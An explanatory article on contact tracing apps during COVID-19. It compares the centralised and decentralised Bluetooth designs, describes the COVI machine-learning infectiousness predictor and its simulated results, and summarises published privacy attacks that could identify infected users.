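# Privacy and surveillance in machine-learning risk models for contact tracing apps

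## How contact tracing apps work and which privacy rules applied to them

Contact tracing means finding the people whom an infected person may have infected, so that they can get tested or stay at home before they infect anyone else. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments, universities and companies wrote phone apps that automated part of this work by recording which phones had been near each other. Most of the apps only warned people who had recently been near a user who tested positive. Some researchers proposed using machine learning (programs that derive their rules from data) to estimate how infectious each user was on each day, and to warn others before anybody had a test result. Such an estimate requires more personal information than a plain warning does, including information from people who may not be ill.

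### Manual tracing and the problem of delay

Health officials normally trace contacts by interview. They ask a person who has tested positive whom they have met, work out who was close enough to be at risk, and tell those people to get tested or quarantine, as Chan, Foster and colleagues (2020) describe in *PACT*. This works well for a disease that spreads mainly after people feel ill. According to *Ethics of digital contact tracing and COVID-19*, contact tracing controlled the 2003 SARS outbreak in China because most transmission happened after symptoms began.

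COVID-19 often spread before symptoms appeared. In *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020) studied 40 pairs of people in which one had very probably infected the other, and estimated an average 37% chance that the infection happened before the first person had symptoms. The share was higher in their model of the whole epidemic, where each infected person infected 2.0 others on average (the reproduction number, R), 0.9 of them before symptoms. An epidemic grows while R is above 1, so presymptomatic spread alone was almost enough to sustain this one. Interviewers who start tracing contacts only after a person has developed symptoms, been tested and received a result are therefore days behind the spread.

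Tracing contacts by interview also had practical limits. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* that health services cannot train interviewers as fast as cases multiply, and that people cannot name the strangers who sat near them on a bus.

An app removes the delay between a positive result and the warning, but only if both people have it. Ferretti and colleagues calculate the success of app-based tracing by multiplying the square of the share of the population using the app, the chance that the app detects an infectious contact, and the drop in infectiousness that follows a warning. If 60% of people use the app, it covers at most 36% of contacts. An April 2021 study, *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing*, concluded that digital tracing was probably insufficient at the low levels of use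 then observed. Tracing by interview could work in principle. *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions*, a 2023 review, includes a model in which tracing holds R below 1 without other measures, provided that tracers reach 90% of contacts within half a day and quarantine is 90% effective, but these conditions are hard to meet by telephone during an epidemic.

### One exposure under the Google-Apple system

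The Google-Apple system, called Exposure Notification, is software the two companies built into Android phones and iPhones in 2020. It handles the Bluetooth signals and the matching, and each country's health authority builds its own app on top of it. Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* explains it with the example of two strangers, Alice and Bob, who have a long conversation a few feet apart.

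Every day Bob's phone draws a new random key. From this key it computes a series of short codes, which it broadcasts one at a time over Bluetooth. Morio, Esiyok and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems*, give the calculation. The system divides time into ten-minute intervals, and the code for interval *j* is

code(*j*) = AES(*K*, *j*)

where AES is a standard cipher and *K* is a second key that the phone derives from the daily one. Anybody who has the daily key can recompute all 144 codes for that day. Somebody who has only the codes cannot work back to the key, or tell that two codes came from the same phone. Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* (2020) also requires the phone to change its Bluetooth address at the same moment as its code, about every 15 minutes, so that an eavesdropper cannot use one to follow the other.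 The broadcast contains no location. It does include, in encrypted form, the strength at which the phone is transmitting, which helps the receiving phone to estimate distance.

Alice's phone scans for codes at least every five minutes and stores each one with the time and the signal strength. Bob's phone records Alice's codes in the same way. For most users nothing more happens, and the phone deletes its own daily keys after 14 days.

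A few days later Bob tests positive. He has to prove this before he can alert others, so that pranksters can't raise false alarms. In the version UC Riverside presented, he types in a PIN from a public health investigator. In Germany's Corona-Warn-App, he scans a QR code at the test site, and after a positive result his phone can fetch a number that allows one upload. If Bob then consents, his phone sends its daily keys for the last 14 days to a server, which publishes them. The server's operator needs very little information for this. COVID Shield, an open-source server written with Canada's 38 million people in mind, receives no identifying detail except the phone's IP address and keeps nothing for longer than 21 days.

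Alice's phone downloads the published keys at least once a day, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and Google evolve Exposure Notification to boost privacy, enhance encryption*. It recomputes Bob's codes and checks them against those it has stored, allowing for clock differences of up to two hours. When it finds a match, the software scores the contact by signal strength and duration. If the score is high enough, Alice gets a notice that she has been near someone with COVID-19, with advice on what to do. The notice does not name Bob, and the health authority does not know that Alice has received it unless she contacts them.

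The scheme closely resembles the academic designs DP-3T and PACT. DP-3T came from a group of European academics led by Carmela Troncoso at EPFL in Lausanne. PACT refers to two separate American projects, one at MIT and the other by Chan and colleagues at the University of Washington with Microsoft. In all of them, the phone makes its own codes, and a person who tests positive publishes the data other phones need to recognise those codes.

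The designs differ in how much of an infected user's movements can be linked from a single upload. In their full white paper of May 2020, Troncoso and colleagues describe three versions of DP-3T. The version with the smallest downloads derives each day's key from the previous day's, so an infected user uploads one key and a date. Anyone who has recorded codes in several places can then see that the same infected person passed through all of them. The most private version uses a fresh random number for every code and lets the user leave out chosen periods, such as Monday morning, but it needs more bandwidth. On the day of Germany's peak, with 6,294 new cases, every phone in the country would have had to download 0.19 megabytes under the first version and 17.29 under the most private one. A compromise with a new key every four hours would have required 2.88 megabytes. The Google-Apple system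 works like that compromise, but with a new key every day.

No contact tracing app can keep everything private, because a person who has met only one other person in two weeks will know whom an alert is about. For this reason, Chan and colleagues think "privacy preserving" is the wrong term for any such system and call theirs "privacy-sensitive".

### Centralised designs, and who can see what

The designs above are decentralised because users' own phones match the contacts. In a centralised design, the authority's server does the matching. The best-known example is ROBERT, which the French institute Inria and Germany's Fraunhofer AISEC developed and France used for its app StopCovid.

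Under ROBERT, Alice's phone registers with the server and receives a permanent number. The server creates each of her codes by encrypting this number together with a time interval, using a key that only the server has, and sends the codes to her phone in batches. When Bob tests positive, his phone uploads the codes it has received from other phones, whereas a Google-Apple phone uploads the keys to the codes it has sent. The server decrypts Bob's uploaded codes, finds Alice's number, and adds the interval to a list of her exposures. When her phone next checks, the server returns 1 if her risk score is over the threshold and 0 otherwise.

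The authority therefore sees the permanent number of everybody who was near a diagnosed user. It can also decrypt any code that a Bluetooth receiver has picked up, and so follow a number from place to place. ROBERT does not link the permanent numbers to names, but NTK, another centralised design, stores each one with the user's phone number. Vaudenay (2020), in *Centralized or Decentralized?*, calls this the major problem of centralised systems and describes the protections against it as "mostly legal". The operator of a decentralised server sees the keys of people who have reported a positive test, and their IP addresses unless it takes steps to avoid that, but not whom they met.

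ROBERT reveals less to other users than a decentralised design does. It publishes no list, and Alice learns only that she was exposed at some point. A decentralised design makes the keys of diagnosed users public, so anyone who recorded codes with times and places can later check which came from an infected person. Vaudenay's examples are a hotel that logs a guest's code at check-in and a shop that logs one when a customer presents a discount card, neither of which would leave a trace. Troncoso and colleagues accept that this can happen. They think the people most at risk are those who share a routine with the snooper, such as a supermarket cashier or a fellow commuter, because friends will tell each other anyway and the snooper cannot put a name to a stranger. The Google-Apple system hides received codes from apps, which makes casual snooping harder but does not stop someone from using a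 separate receiver. A central server does not fully solve the problem either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, observes that someone who turns on Bluetooth only when near one person can learn that person's status from a single alert.

Centralised designs put all users at risk from the authority, while decentralised designs put diagnosed users at risk from anyone. Vaudenay holds that any ranking of the two is subjective. EFF disagrees, arguing that a database of who meets whom would be valuable to police interested in dissidents and to employers interested in union organisers, and would be hard to destroy afterwards. Vaudenay answers this kind of criticism by noting that ROBERT sends contacts to the server separately and through anonymous channels, so the server sees a list of exposed numbers but no map of meetings. EFF has the stronger argument on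 this point, because Vaudenay's defence depends on the anonymous channels, and Morio and colleagues report that nobody ever deployed a system to provide them.

Another argument for centralisation, made in *ROBERT*, is that a central server protects against malicious users, who might otherwise make the warnings unreliable. Morio and colleagues tested this with an automated proof tool and found 27 attack patterns that could produce false alerts across ROBERT, DP-3T and the German app. Their results suggest that the centralised design was more vulnerable to false alerts on a mass scale.

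### Spring 2020

These designs appeared within a few weeks of each other, and partly in competition:

- On 1 April a European consortium called PEPP-PT announced itself. It had both centralised and decentralised projects under its roof, DP-3T among them.
- In early April the DP-3T group and both PACT groups released their designs. (Morio and colleagues date the DP-3T proposal to March.)
- On 10 April Google and Apple announced their joint system, which Apple described as a way to help governments and health agencies with "user privacy and security central to the design".
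- In the middle of April the consortium split. TU Wien's *Contact Tracing* puts this down to major disagreements between the projects; the DP-3T members complained, by Vaudenay's account, that PEPP-PT was not transparent.
- On 18 and 19 April the teams that had stayed published ROBERT and NTK.
- On 22 April Google and Apple renamed their specification from "Contact Tracing" to "Exposure Notification".
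- On 2 June France launched StopCovid.

Hundreds of academics signed a joint statement in this period, warning that some designs could turn into surveillance through "mission creep". Some of the pressure towards decentralised apps was practical. Vaudenay cites Italian researchers who noted that the Google-Apple system made it hardly possible to build a centralised app.

### From an alert to a risk estimate

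All of these designs are forms of binary contact tracing, in which the app warns only the recent contacts of a person who tests positive. Bengio, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Infectiousness for Proactive Contact Tracing*, describe several problems with waiting for a positive test. People seldom get tested before they have symptoms, but infectiousness seems to peak before symptoms appear. People who never develop symptoms may never get tested. Results take a day or two, tests miss many infections, and in 2020 many places were short of tests.

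Proactive contact tracing gives each phone a trained model that estimates how infectious its owner has been on each of the last 14 days. The app uses today's estimate to advise the user, and the estimates for earlier days to send graded risk messages to people the user met on those days. Someone can receive a warning even if nobody in the chain of contacts has tested positive.

A machine-learning risk model needs much more than a test result. It uses the user's age, sex, existing illnesses and habits such as smoking, which hardly change, along with the symptoms and test results that the user reports from day to day. It also needs the number of encounters each day and the risk level of each person met. The *COVI White Paper* (2020), which described the Canadian app meant to use such a model, adds the distance and duration of encounters. It also lists stigmatisation and the abuse of personal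 data among the dangers.

Proactive tracing also changes who sends information. Under PACT, a user who never reports a positive test only broadcasts random codes. Under proactive tracing, a new cough can change the user's risk estimate, and the phone then sends updated messages to people the user has met. Information derived from a person's health can therefore leave their phone even if they were never infected.

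### The privacy rules

Most of the legal terms used to judge these apps come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and regulators elsewhere use many of them too.

Consent is a person's free, specific and informed agreement to a use of their data. Bob's phone, for instance, uploads his keys only after he agrees, which is a separate decision from installing the app. Vaudenay doubts that both decisions would always be free, since users may face pressure to install the app and to report.

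Data minimisation means that an organisation may collect and keep only the data necessary for its stated purpose. The Google-Apple system detects nearby phones by Bluetooth, so it does not need to collect anyone's location. The rule is fairly easy to apply to a binary app but harder to apply to a risk model, because almost any fact about a person's health might improve the prediction a little. Somebody has to decide how much a question about smoking, for example, must improve the prediction to count as necessary.

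Purpose limitation forbids collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. European regulators applied this principle to tracing apps in guidelines issued in April 2020. The DP-3T group, for example, declined to build in data collection for epidemiologists, although it recognised that the data might be very valuable to them. Daniel Therrien, then Canada's privacy commissioner, was more flexible. He said on 29 May 2020 that decentralised systems generally protect privacy better, but that some central collection was acceptable if a public health authority deemed the data necessary, for instance to know where outbreaks were (openparliament.ca, 2020).

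Pseudonymised data replace a person's name with a code but might still be traceable to that person. ROBERT's permanent numbers are an example, and EFF warns that such numbers can often be linked to real people with little effort. The GDPR treats pseudonymised data as personal data, so it still applies to apps that remove names.

Function creep is the gradual use of a system, or of its data, for purposes other than the original one. Vaudenay describes a hypothetical burglary in which a Bluetooth sensor records a code from the burglar's phone, and police then search suspects' tracing apps for a match. In an actual case in Israel, security data was used for public health. Keshet (2020), in *Fear of panoptic surveillance*, recounts how the government on 17 March 2020 authorised the Israel Security Agency to use its store of mobile-phone locations to find people who had crossed paths with patients.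 Six days later the Ministry of Health released a voluntary app for much the same purpose. Keshet also collected comments from Israeli news sites, and one commenter predicted that the police would get access to the surveillance next.

A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of a project's risks to people and the measures against them. The GDPR requires an organisation to complete one before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. For an app like StopCovid, the assessment would have to consider what happens if someone steals the server's secret key, since the thief could link every code a phone had ever broadcast. Vaudenay proposes changing the key regularly, so that a theft exposes only a limited period.

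## COVI's infectiousness predictor and the privacy limits built into it

Some of COVI's developers worked at Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. Bengio and colleagues published the app's infectiousness predictor in October 2020 and later presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The Canadian government had already declined to endorse the app, so nobody used the predictor on a real phone, and all the evidence about its performance comes from simulations.

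COVI's developers had to trade accuracy against privacy. A predictor is more accurate with more data about the people its user has met, but the developers wanted each phone to hold as little of that data as possible.

### Inputs and output

The predictor runs on the user's own phone. It uses a health profile that the user enters once, along with the symptoms and test results from each of the last 14 days and the encounters with other app users over the same period. In the simulations, an encounter meant being within about two metres of someone for at least 15 minutes.

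For each encounter, the phone stores the day and the other person's risk level on a 16-step scale, but not a name, place or time of day.

The predictor outputs 14 numbers, each an estimate of the user's infectiousness on one day. Suppose Alice develops a fever on Friday, and her phone raises its estimates for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. The Friday estimate changes the advice she gets, which ranges from washing her hands to staying at home. The Wednesday and Thursday estimates go to the phones of people she met on those days.

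Those phones recalculate their own users' infectiousness and may send updates in turn. According to the *COVI White Paper*, a jump in one person's risk fades quickly as it passes through the network, because the chance of transmission in any single encounter is tiny and the app rounds away small changes.

### Training on a simulated Montreal

A model of this kind normally learns from examples with known answers. Here the answer would be how infectious a person was on a given day, which nobody can observe directly, so the developers trained the predictor on simulated people.

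Their simulator was COVI-AgentSim, an agent-based simulator of Montreal. Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues (2020), in *COVI-AgentSim*, describe how it works. It creates a population with the ages, households and jobs found in the census, and moves each person between home, work or school, and places such as shops and restaurants. When an infectious person is close to a susceptible one for long enough, the virus passes between them with probability

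*P* = 1 − e^(−λ)

where λ grows in proportion to the susceptible person's age-related risk, a factor for the infectious person's symptoms, a factor for the location, and the amount of virus given off during the encounter. A newly infected person gets a course of illness, with a viral load that rises and falls over the following days, and symptoms that depend on it. Some simulated people also have colds or flu, so a cough does not always mean COVID-19. The simulated tests miss many infections: four days after infection, 67% of results are false negatives.

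The *COVI White Paper* explains how the simulator and the predictor fit together. The simulator works forwards, from infections to the symptoms and test results they cause. The predictor has to work backwards, using everything a phone can record (*X*) to estimate everything hidden (*Z*), such as who is infected and how infectious they are. An exact calculation would take far too long, but the developers can easily run the simulator many times to produce as many matched pairs of *X* and *Z* as they want, then fit a neural network to the pairs.

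Bengio and colleagues took their pairs from 240 runs of the simulator, with settings that varied from run to run so that the network would not depend on one particular set of assumptions. They fitted the network by minimising the squared error,

loss = Σ (*ŷ* − *y*)²

where *y* is a simulated person's true infectiousness on a day, *ŷ* is the network's estimate, and the sum covers all the days and people in the training data. The estimate that minimises a squared error is an average. If one in ten people with a certain history has an infectiousness of 0.8 and the other nine have none, the best estimate for all ten is 0.08. The predictor's output is therefore an expected value, and a middling number may describe somebody who is not infected at all.

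Training the predictor was difficult because the risk levels it estimates on one phone become inputs to the predictors on other phones. To generate the first training data, the developers used a simple hand-written rule to produce these levels in the simulation. Once a trained network replaces the rule on every phone, the levels follow a different pattern from those in its training data, and its estimates may get worse. Bengio and colleagues therefore retrained the network in rounds, each time rerunning the simulated epidemic with the current network on the phones and training it on the new data.

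The developers also planned to keep training the predictor on data from real users who agreed to share it. This data would contain only *X*, since real users cannot report how infectious they were. The White Paper proposes adjusting the simulator and the predictor together until the simulator produces data like the data from the phones. The app never launched, so this stage did not happen.

### What the phone could not record

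Privacy decisions shaped many of the predictor's features. The White Paper lists the information the developers gave up and explains how each loss affects accuracy.

COVI deletes the exact time of an encounter and keeps only the day, because somebody who knew the hour could often work out whom they had been with. The hour would have helped the predictor distinguish, for example, an encounter at work from a night in the same bed. Without it, the encounters of one day have no order, so a network that reads its inputs in sequence would need an arbitrary one. Bengio and colleagues therefore chose two designs whose results do not depend on the order of encounters. One is a Deep Sets network, which processes each encounter separately and then combines the results into a single summary. The other is a Set Transformer, which compares the encounters with one another before combining them. Both can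 handle any number of encounters, which may range from three to three hundred per user over two weeks.

COVI also does not record precise locations. These would help predict infectiousness, because the virus is more common in some neighbourhoods than in others. The developers planned to partly make up for this with census data about broad postal areas.

The most damaging omission was the contact graph, the record of who met whom. With a contact graph, the standard way to estimate everyone's risk would be belief propagation. Each phone sends its user's risk estimate to the phones of their contacts, which update their own estimates and pass them on until the numbers stop changing. Before Alice's phone sends an estimate to Bob's, it has to subtract any evidence that came from Bob, or his own risk will return to him as if it were new evidence. To do this, the phone needs to know which of the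 messages it received came from Bob.

A COVI message does not reveal the sender's phone number or IP address, and it arrives after a random delay of up to a day, so its recipient, Alice, cannot easily connect a change in her risk with a particular meeting. The White Paper therefore rules out belief propagation. The neural network has to estimate Alice's risk from unsigned messages, some of which may reflect risk that started with her.

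### The problem of repeated meetings

Hiding the sender causes another error that is easier to quantify. The White Paper compares two people who each had 100 encounters of 15 minutes over a few days, one always with the same housemate and the other with a different person each time.

For illustration, suppose that anybody they meet has a 5% chance of being infectious, and that an encounter with an infectious person passes on the virus 5% of the time. The first person can only catch the virus if the housemate has it. Their risk is

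0.05 × (1 − 0.95^100) ≈ 5%

The second person faces 100 separate chances, each of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%:

1 − (1 − 0.0025)^100 ≈ 22%

A phone that cannot tell the two situations apart has the same 100 messages in both. If it treats every message as coming from a new person, it will overestimate the first user's risk more than fourfold, and the app will needlessly advise people who live together or share an office to stay at home. If it treats all the messages as coming from one person, it will badly underestimate a cashier's risk.

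The app therefore has to guess which messages belong together. Gupta and colleagues set out the method they used in the simulator:

1. The phone puts all messages from the same day with a similar risk level into one cluster. With 16 levels, this gives at most 16 new clusters a day.
2. When somebody's estimated risk changes, their phone sends one update for every encounter it affects. Each update gives the day of the encounter, the old level and the new one.
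3. If there are fewer updates than messages in the cluster, the phone splits the cluster in two, with the updated messages in one part and the rest in the other.

Suppose Alice has five encounters on Monday, all with people at level 3. Her phone groups them into one cluster. On Wednesday, two updates arrive, each changing one of the Monday encounters from level 3 to level 9. The phone now treats those two encounters as contact with one person and the other three as contact with another.

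The clustering method can mistake several people for one, or one person for several. Five strangers on a bus with the same risk level look like one person until one of them sends an update. A housemate gets a new cluster every day, because the phone only groups messages within a day. Gupta and colleagues do not claim that the algorithm is optimal, and leave the balance between privacy and precision to future work. Clustering may also improve security. According to the White Paper, an attacker could use a modified app to imitate a thousand infected people in one place, and a predictor that counted simultaneous high-risk contacts as one would limit the damage. The developers planned to test whether this would make predictions less accurate.

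Improving the clustering would make the predictor more accurate, but it would also bring Alice's phone closer to holding a list of the people she has met, so better software alone cannot remove the conflict between accuracy and privacy. The developers chose a coarse scale of 16 levels partly to protect senders, and this scale also makes clustering harder because many people share each level.

*Decentralised, privacy-preserving Bayesian inference for mobile phone contact tracing* (2020) proposes a different way to link encounters with the same person. Senders publish daily keys, much as in the Google-Apple system. A phone can then recognise repeated encounters on the same day because one key matches several of its stored codes. For encounters on different days, people who know each other, such as members of a household, could let their phones confirm directly which encounters they shared.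 For strangers, the app would ask the user for help when two messages probably came from the same person, since someone who visits the same coffee shop every morning might recognise the pattern. This would improve the estimate, but it would also ask users to work out who around them sent a warning, which COVI's developers took care to prevent.

### Results in simulation

The simplest way to lower R is to send everyone home, so a fair test has to account for how much freedom each method leaves people. Bengio and colleagues compared methods at equal average mobility, meaning that people had about the same number of contacts under each. Any method that had a lower R therefore did so by choosing better whom to restrict.

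Each experiment simulated 3,000 people for 50 days, with 60% of them using the app, and was repeated with 12 random seeds. Binary contact tracing had a 12% advantage in R over no tracing, and the two neural networks had advantages of 25% and 31%.

Some of this gain comes from the additional data and would be available without a neural network. Gupta and colleagues used the same simulator to test hand-written rules based on symptoms, test results and risk messages. At 60% adoption, the rules reduced R by 17.4% compared with no tracing, and binary tracing reduced it by 10.7%. Bengio and colleagues found a similar 12% reduction for binary tracing, so the two sets of experiments are roughly comparable. On these figures, the extra health data and messages account for about a third to a half of the improvement over binary tracing, and the learned model accounts for the rest.

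The results are weaker with fewer users. In tests by Bengio and colleagues, every digital method still slowed the epidemic at lower adoption rates. Gupta and colleagues found that at low adoption, both their rules and binary tracing performed close to no tracing, and that at very low rates the difference between their rules and binary tracing was no longer statistically significant. Proactive tracing depends on both people having the app just as much as binary tracing does.

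Bengio and colleagues also counted how many healthy people each method told to quarantine, because a method that relies on early, uncertain signs will keep some uninfected people from working. Gupta and colleagues estimated the cost of quarantine in general. In 90-day runs with 3,000 people, their rules saved about 58 years of healthy life compared with no tracing, while binary tracing saved about 10, with a standard error of 7. More people quarantined under the rules, which cost $755,000 in lost work, compared with $223,000 for binary tracing. The rules still cost less per year of healthy life saved, at $13,000 compared with $22,300. The calculation includes lost work but no cost for disclosing health information.

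### What the simulations leave open

Bengio and colleagues trained and tested the networks on the same simulator. The results show that a network can infer hidden infections from limited data when symptoms, tests and contacts behave as the simulator assumes. How much accuracy the networks would lose in a real city is unknown.

Several of the assumptions favour the app. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of Bluetooth might be unrealistic, and that they assume the app is always open on the screen and able to communicate. They had no research on how people would respond to moderate advice, such as a suggestion to be more careful this week, so they gave each milder level of advice half the effect of the next stricter one. Proactive tracing depends on these intermediate levels much more than binary tracing does.

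The simulator also cannot show which questions the app needs to ask. COVI's health profile was to include smoking, but Gupta and colleagues left smoking out when they modelled who would become seriously ill, because the evidence on it was uncertain. A predictor trained only on their simulations was therefore unlikely to show whether the question was useful. Data minimisation requires establishing this before an app collects the data, and only data from real patients could have done so.

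Evidence from deployed apps suggests caution about simulated benefits. *Value of risk-contact data from digital contact monitoring apps in infectious disease* (Schoot Uiterkamp, van Dijk and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers still do not agree on how far tracing apps reduced infections. In field data, few of the cases found only through an app had no symptoms, so most of these people might have been found anyway if they were willing to get tested when they fell ill. These findings concern binary apps, and a proactive app might do better because it does not wait for a test. But they show how much the benefit depends on behaviour, such as willingness to get tested, that a simulator has to assume.

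The Dutch app CoronaMelder also gives an idea of realistic adoption. People downloaded it more than 5.8 million times, but only between 1.9 and 3.4 million were using it at any one time, in a country of about 17.5 million. Even 3.4 million users is less than 20% of the population, a third of the rate in the main COVI experiments. Since coverage depends on the square of adoption, fewer than 4% of contacts would be between two users.

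Privacy protection also makes it harder to measure how well these apps worked. CoronaMelder did not record who received a warning, so researchers know how many infected users sent warnings but not how many contacts got one, or whether those contacts were infected. Schoot Uiterkamp and colleagues obtained better data from a separate Dutch app, COVID RADAR, in which more than 250,000 people anonymously answered short questionnaires about symptoms, contacts and test results. They could estimate the national reproduction number from just the daily average number of contacts and the daily average number of contacts with infected people, and their estimates agreed well with official figures. A health authority can therefore tell whether an epidemic is growing from very little data, and needs detailed records like those COVI used only to predict the risk of individuals.

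### Replacing the network with rules

In March 2023, many of the same researchers published *Proactive Contact Tracing* (Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues, 2023), which describes a version that uses rules instead of a neural network. They write that they chose rules because doctors and health officials can read them and understand why the app makes a recommendation, and because the rules run quickly even on old phones. They add that early work on deep-learning predictors had revealed particular design and deployment problems.

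The app estimates the user's 14-day risk separately from each type of data. It then takes the highest estimate for each day, including the one it made the day before. A mild symptom such as a cough leads to moderate advice, and a negative test lowers part of the risk history. The earlier rules from 2020 worked the same way. A message at the highest level made the recipient a high risk, and a message at the high level made them a moderate risk, so the risk fell one step with each link in the chain.

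Taking the highest value has a privacy advantage that the researchers do not discuss. A hundred messages from a housemate have the same effect as one, so the phone does not need to infer which messages came from the same person. But a hundred messages from different strangers also count as one, so the cashier's estimated risk is too low.

The researchers simulated 10,000 people for 75 days and compared the rules with binary tracing and with quarantining only the households of people who tested positive. They divided the share of the population infected by the average number of daily contacts, so a lower number means fewer infections for the same amount of contact. The rules did better than binary tracing at every adoption rate from 20% to 60%. At 60% adoption, they also generally kept fewer people in quarantine. At 30%, they prevented more infections but did not reduce the number in quarantine,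 and the researchers concluded that low adoption would require a more sophisticated predictor.

The standard settings in these simulations were optimistic. On any day, 98% of app users followed the recommendations, and users had an 80% chance of reporting their symptoms. The researchers varied one setting at a time and found that performance changed drastically with the share of users who followed the advice. They did not test what happens when adoption, compliance and symptom reporting are all low at once, as they could be in a country where people distrust the app. The study also predates the Omicron variant, which produced many more infections without symptoms.

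The rules need as much personal data as the neural network. Users still report their symptoms and medical details, and phones still send graded estimates of infectiousness. But because experts write the rules, nobody needs a large collection of health records to train the model, which removes one reason for sending users' data to a central server.

### Learning from a record of who met whom

*Graph Learning for Bidirectional Disease Contact Tracing on Real Human Mobility Data* (Hurtado and Marculescu, January 2025) shows what is possible when researchers do have the contact graph. It uses a dataset from the location-data company Foursquare that lists the places mobile devices visited and how long they stayed. The data cover Austin, Texas, from May to August 2020, with 36,000 to 48,000 devices each month. The researchers treated each device as a person and connected two people if they were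 at the same venue within the same hour.

The dataset contains no health information, so the researchers simulated infections by infecting 1% of the people and letting the virus spread along their connections. They then trained a model to decide, for each contact of an infected person, whether that contact had passed on the virus. Usually only one of many contacts is the source, so the researchers gave the model an additional input. Starting from people who had just tested positive, they followed the contacts backwards, giving each step half the weight of the one before. Somebody who lies on the paths to several positive cases gets a high score and is a likely common source. Going two steps back gave the best results.

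The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its identifications that were correct with the share of true transmissions it found, was between 0.81 and 0.94 depending on the month. The researchers then used the model for bidirectional tracing. In their simulation, ordinary tracing isolated only the people who tested positive. Bidirectional tracing also looked for the person who infected them and quarantined that person's other contacts. When only 1% of people with symptoms got a test, R was 1.33 with no measures, 1.27 with ordinary tracing and 0.54 with bidirectional tracing. The largest reduction they report is 71%.

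This is much higher than the 31% from COVI's best network, but the numbers are not comparable. Hurtado and Marculescu did not adjust for the number of people each method kept at home, and assumed everyone in quarantine stayed there. They also treated everybody in a venue during the same hour as in contact, whether in a small café or a supermarket. The F1 score measures how well the model found infections that the researchers had created with their own rules. They point out that no public dataset combines large-scale contacts with health records, so nobody can check the method against real transmissions.

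The three methods need very different data:

| | Bengio and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues, 2023 | Hurtado and Marculescu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health data | Profile, daily symptoms, test results | Profile, daily symptoms, test results | Test results of some people with symptoms |
| Data about contacts | Day and risk level, sender hidden | Risk level for each day, sender hidden | Which devices met, where and at what hour |
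| Where the data are | On each user's phone | On each user's phone, or on a server in a centralised version | In one central dataset |
| Data for building the model | Simulated epidemics, later also volunteers' records | Expert knowledge | Real movements with simulated infections |

The graph method asks people for almost no health information, but it depends on exact times, locations and the contact graph, all of which COVI's developers had removed. It can also include people who have never agreed to take part in contact tracing, because in the Austin data a device becomes part of the graph when it visits a venue. A COVI user's phone would have exchanged risk levels only with the phones of other people who had installed the app. Hurtado and Marculescu describe their proposal as an "always-ready" surveillance system, which would require somebody to keep collecting the movements of healthy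 people between epidemics.

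## What COVI's risk messages could reveal, and to whom

COVI's phones stored little about the people their users met, but they had to exchange messages, and a message can reveal its sender even if it carries no name. In the *COVI White Paper*, the developers considered what other users, businesses, scammers and the authority running the servers might learn, and admitted that they could not stop every attack. Two of them, Ippolito and Yu, had examined the privacy of TraceTogether, Singapore's tracing app, in March 2020, before they worked on COVI (Cho, Ippolito and Yu, 2020, *Contact Tracing Mobile Apps for COVID-19*).

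### The leak that no app can remove

Anyone who has met only one person recently knows whom an alert is about. Huang, Yegneswaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Privacy and Integrity Risks of Contact-Tracing Applications*, see this as a conflict between a tracing app's promise to hide who is infected and its promise to give timely and accurate warnings. An app could protect the infected contact by withholding the alert, but then the exposed person would not know they were at risk. Adding random errors to the alerts would also hide the contact, but Hammoud and Yu (2020), in *Privacy-accuracy trade-offs in noisy digital exposure notifications*, proved that this makes the warnings less accurate.

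In COVI, a single encounter on a given day was enough for this to happen, because each risk message gave the day of the encounter. Alice did not need to have spent two weeks with one person. The app would have shown her only advice, not the day or the other person's risk level. But the developers assumed in their analysis that she could see the day, because someone with a modified app can read whatever their phone receives.

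### Identifying a sender with ten devices

Most people meet many others, so a snooper has to separate one contact from the rest. The developers' main example is a 1,000-room hotel that wants to know which guests have COVID-19.

The simplest way for a hotel to identify the guest behind a warning is to leave a phone running the app in every room. If the phone in Room 314 later receives a warning about 1 June, the hotel looks up who slept there that night. An authority could prevent this by tying each copy of the app to a real person, since a hotel with 1,000 rooms could not easily obtain 1,000 copies. However, the hotel needs only ten copies, such as those of ten employees. It gives each room its own pattern of ten digits, one digit per employee. At night the employees walk the corridors, and each turns on their phone only outside the rooms that have a 1 in that employee's position. Ten digits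 allow 2^10 = 1,024 patterns, which is enough for every room. If only employees 1, 3 and 5 later receive a warning about 1 June, the hotel looks up the room with the pattern 1010100000.

A device in each room could imitate the right combination of employees, so nobody would have to walk the corridors. The tracing system cannot detect this, since the devices behave like people who happened to pass those rooms. Each additional account doubles the number of rooms the hotel can cover. If several guests send warnings about the same night, the patterns overlap and become harder to read. In many decentralised designs, though, the hotel would not need patterns, because phones do the matching themselves and an attacker can check every recorded encounter separately.

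The same trick works with time instead of rooms. Nine accounts give 512 patterns, enough to give each of the 288 five-minute periods in a day its own. A malicious user, whom the developers call Mallory, could find out which five minutes she was exposed in. If Bob was the only person near her then, she knows that he has tested positive. She needs only one phone, because a modified app can pretend to be nine users.

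Mallory can also learn about Bob's movements. Suppose Bob is a stranger who often takes the same bus as her. Their phones change codes every few minutes, so she normally cannot tell that her encounters were all with one person. When Bob tests positive, she gets a warning for each encounter at about the same time. If few people in the city are infected, she can infer that the warnings concern one person, which gives her a partial record of where he has been and when.

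An institution with many receivers could track infected users across a whole city. *Inherent privacy limitations of decentralized automatic contact tracing system*, a letter by several of COVI's developers (Bengio, Ippolito and colleagues), explains how. If receivers at two neighbouring street corners pick up codes later linked to infected people, and the times fit someone walking between the corners, both codes probably came from the same person. The institution can join such sightings into a route even when many users send warnings on the same day. The letter compares this with cameras and face recognition, but notes that receivers are easier to hide.

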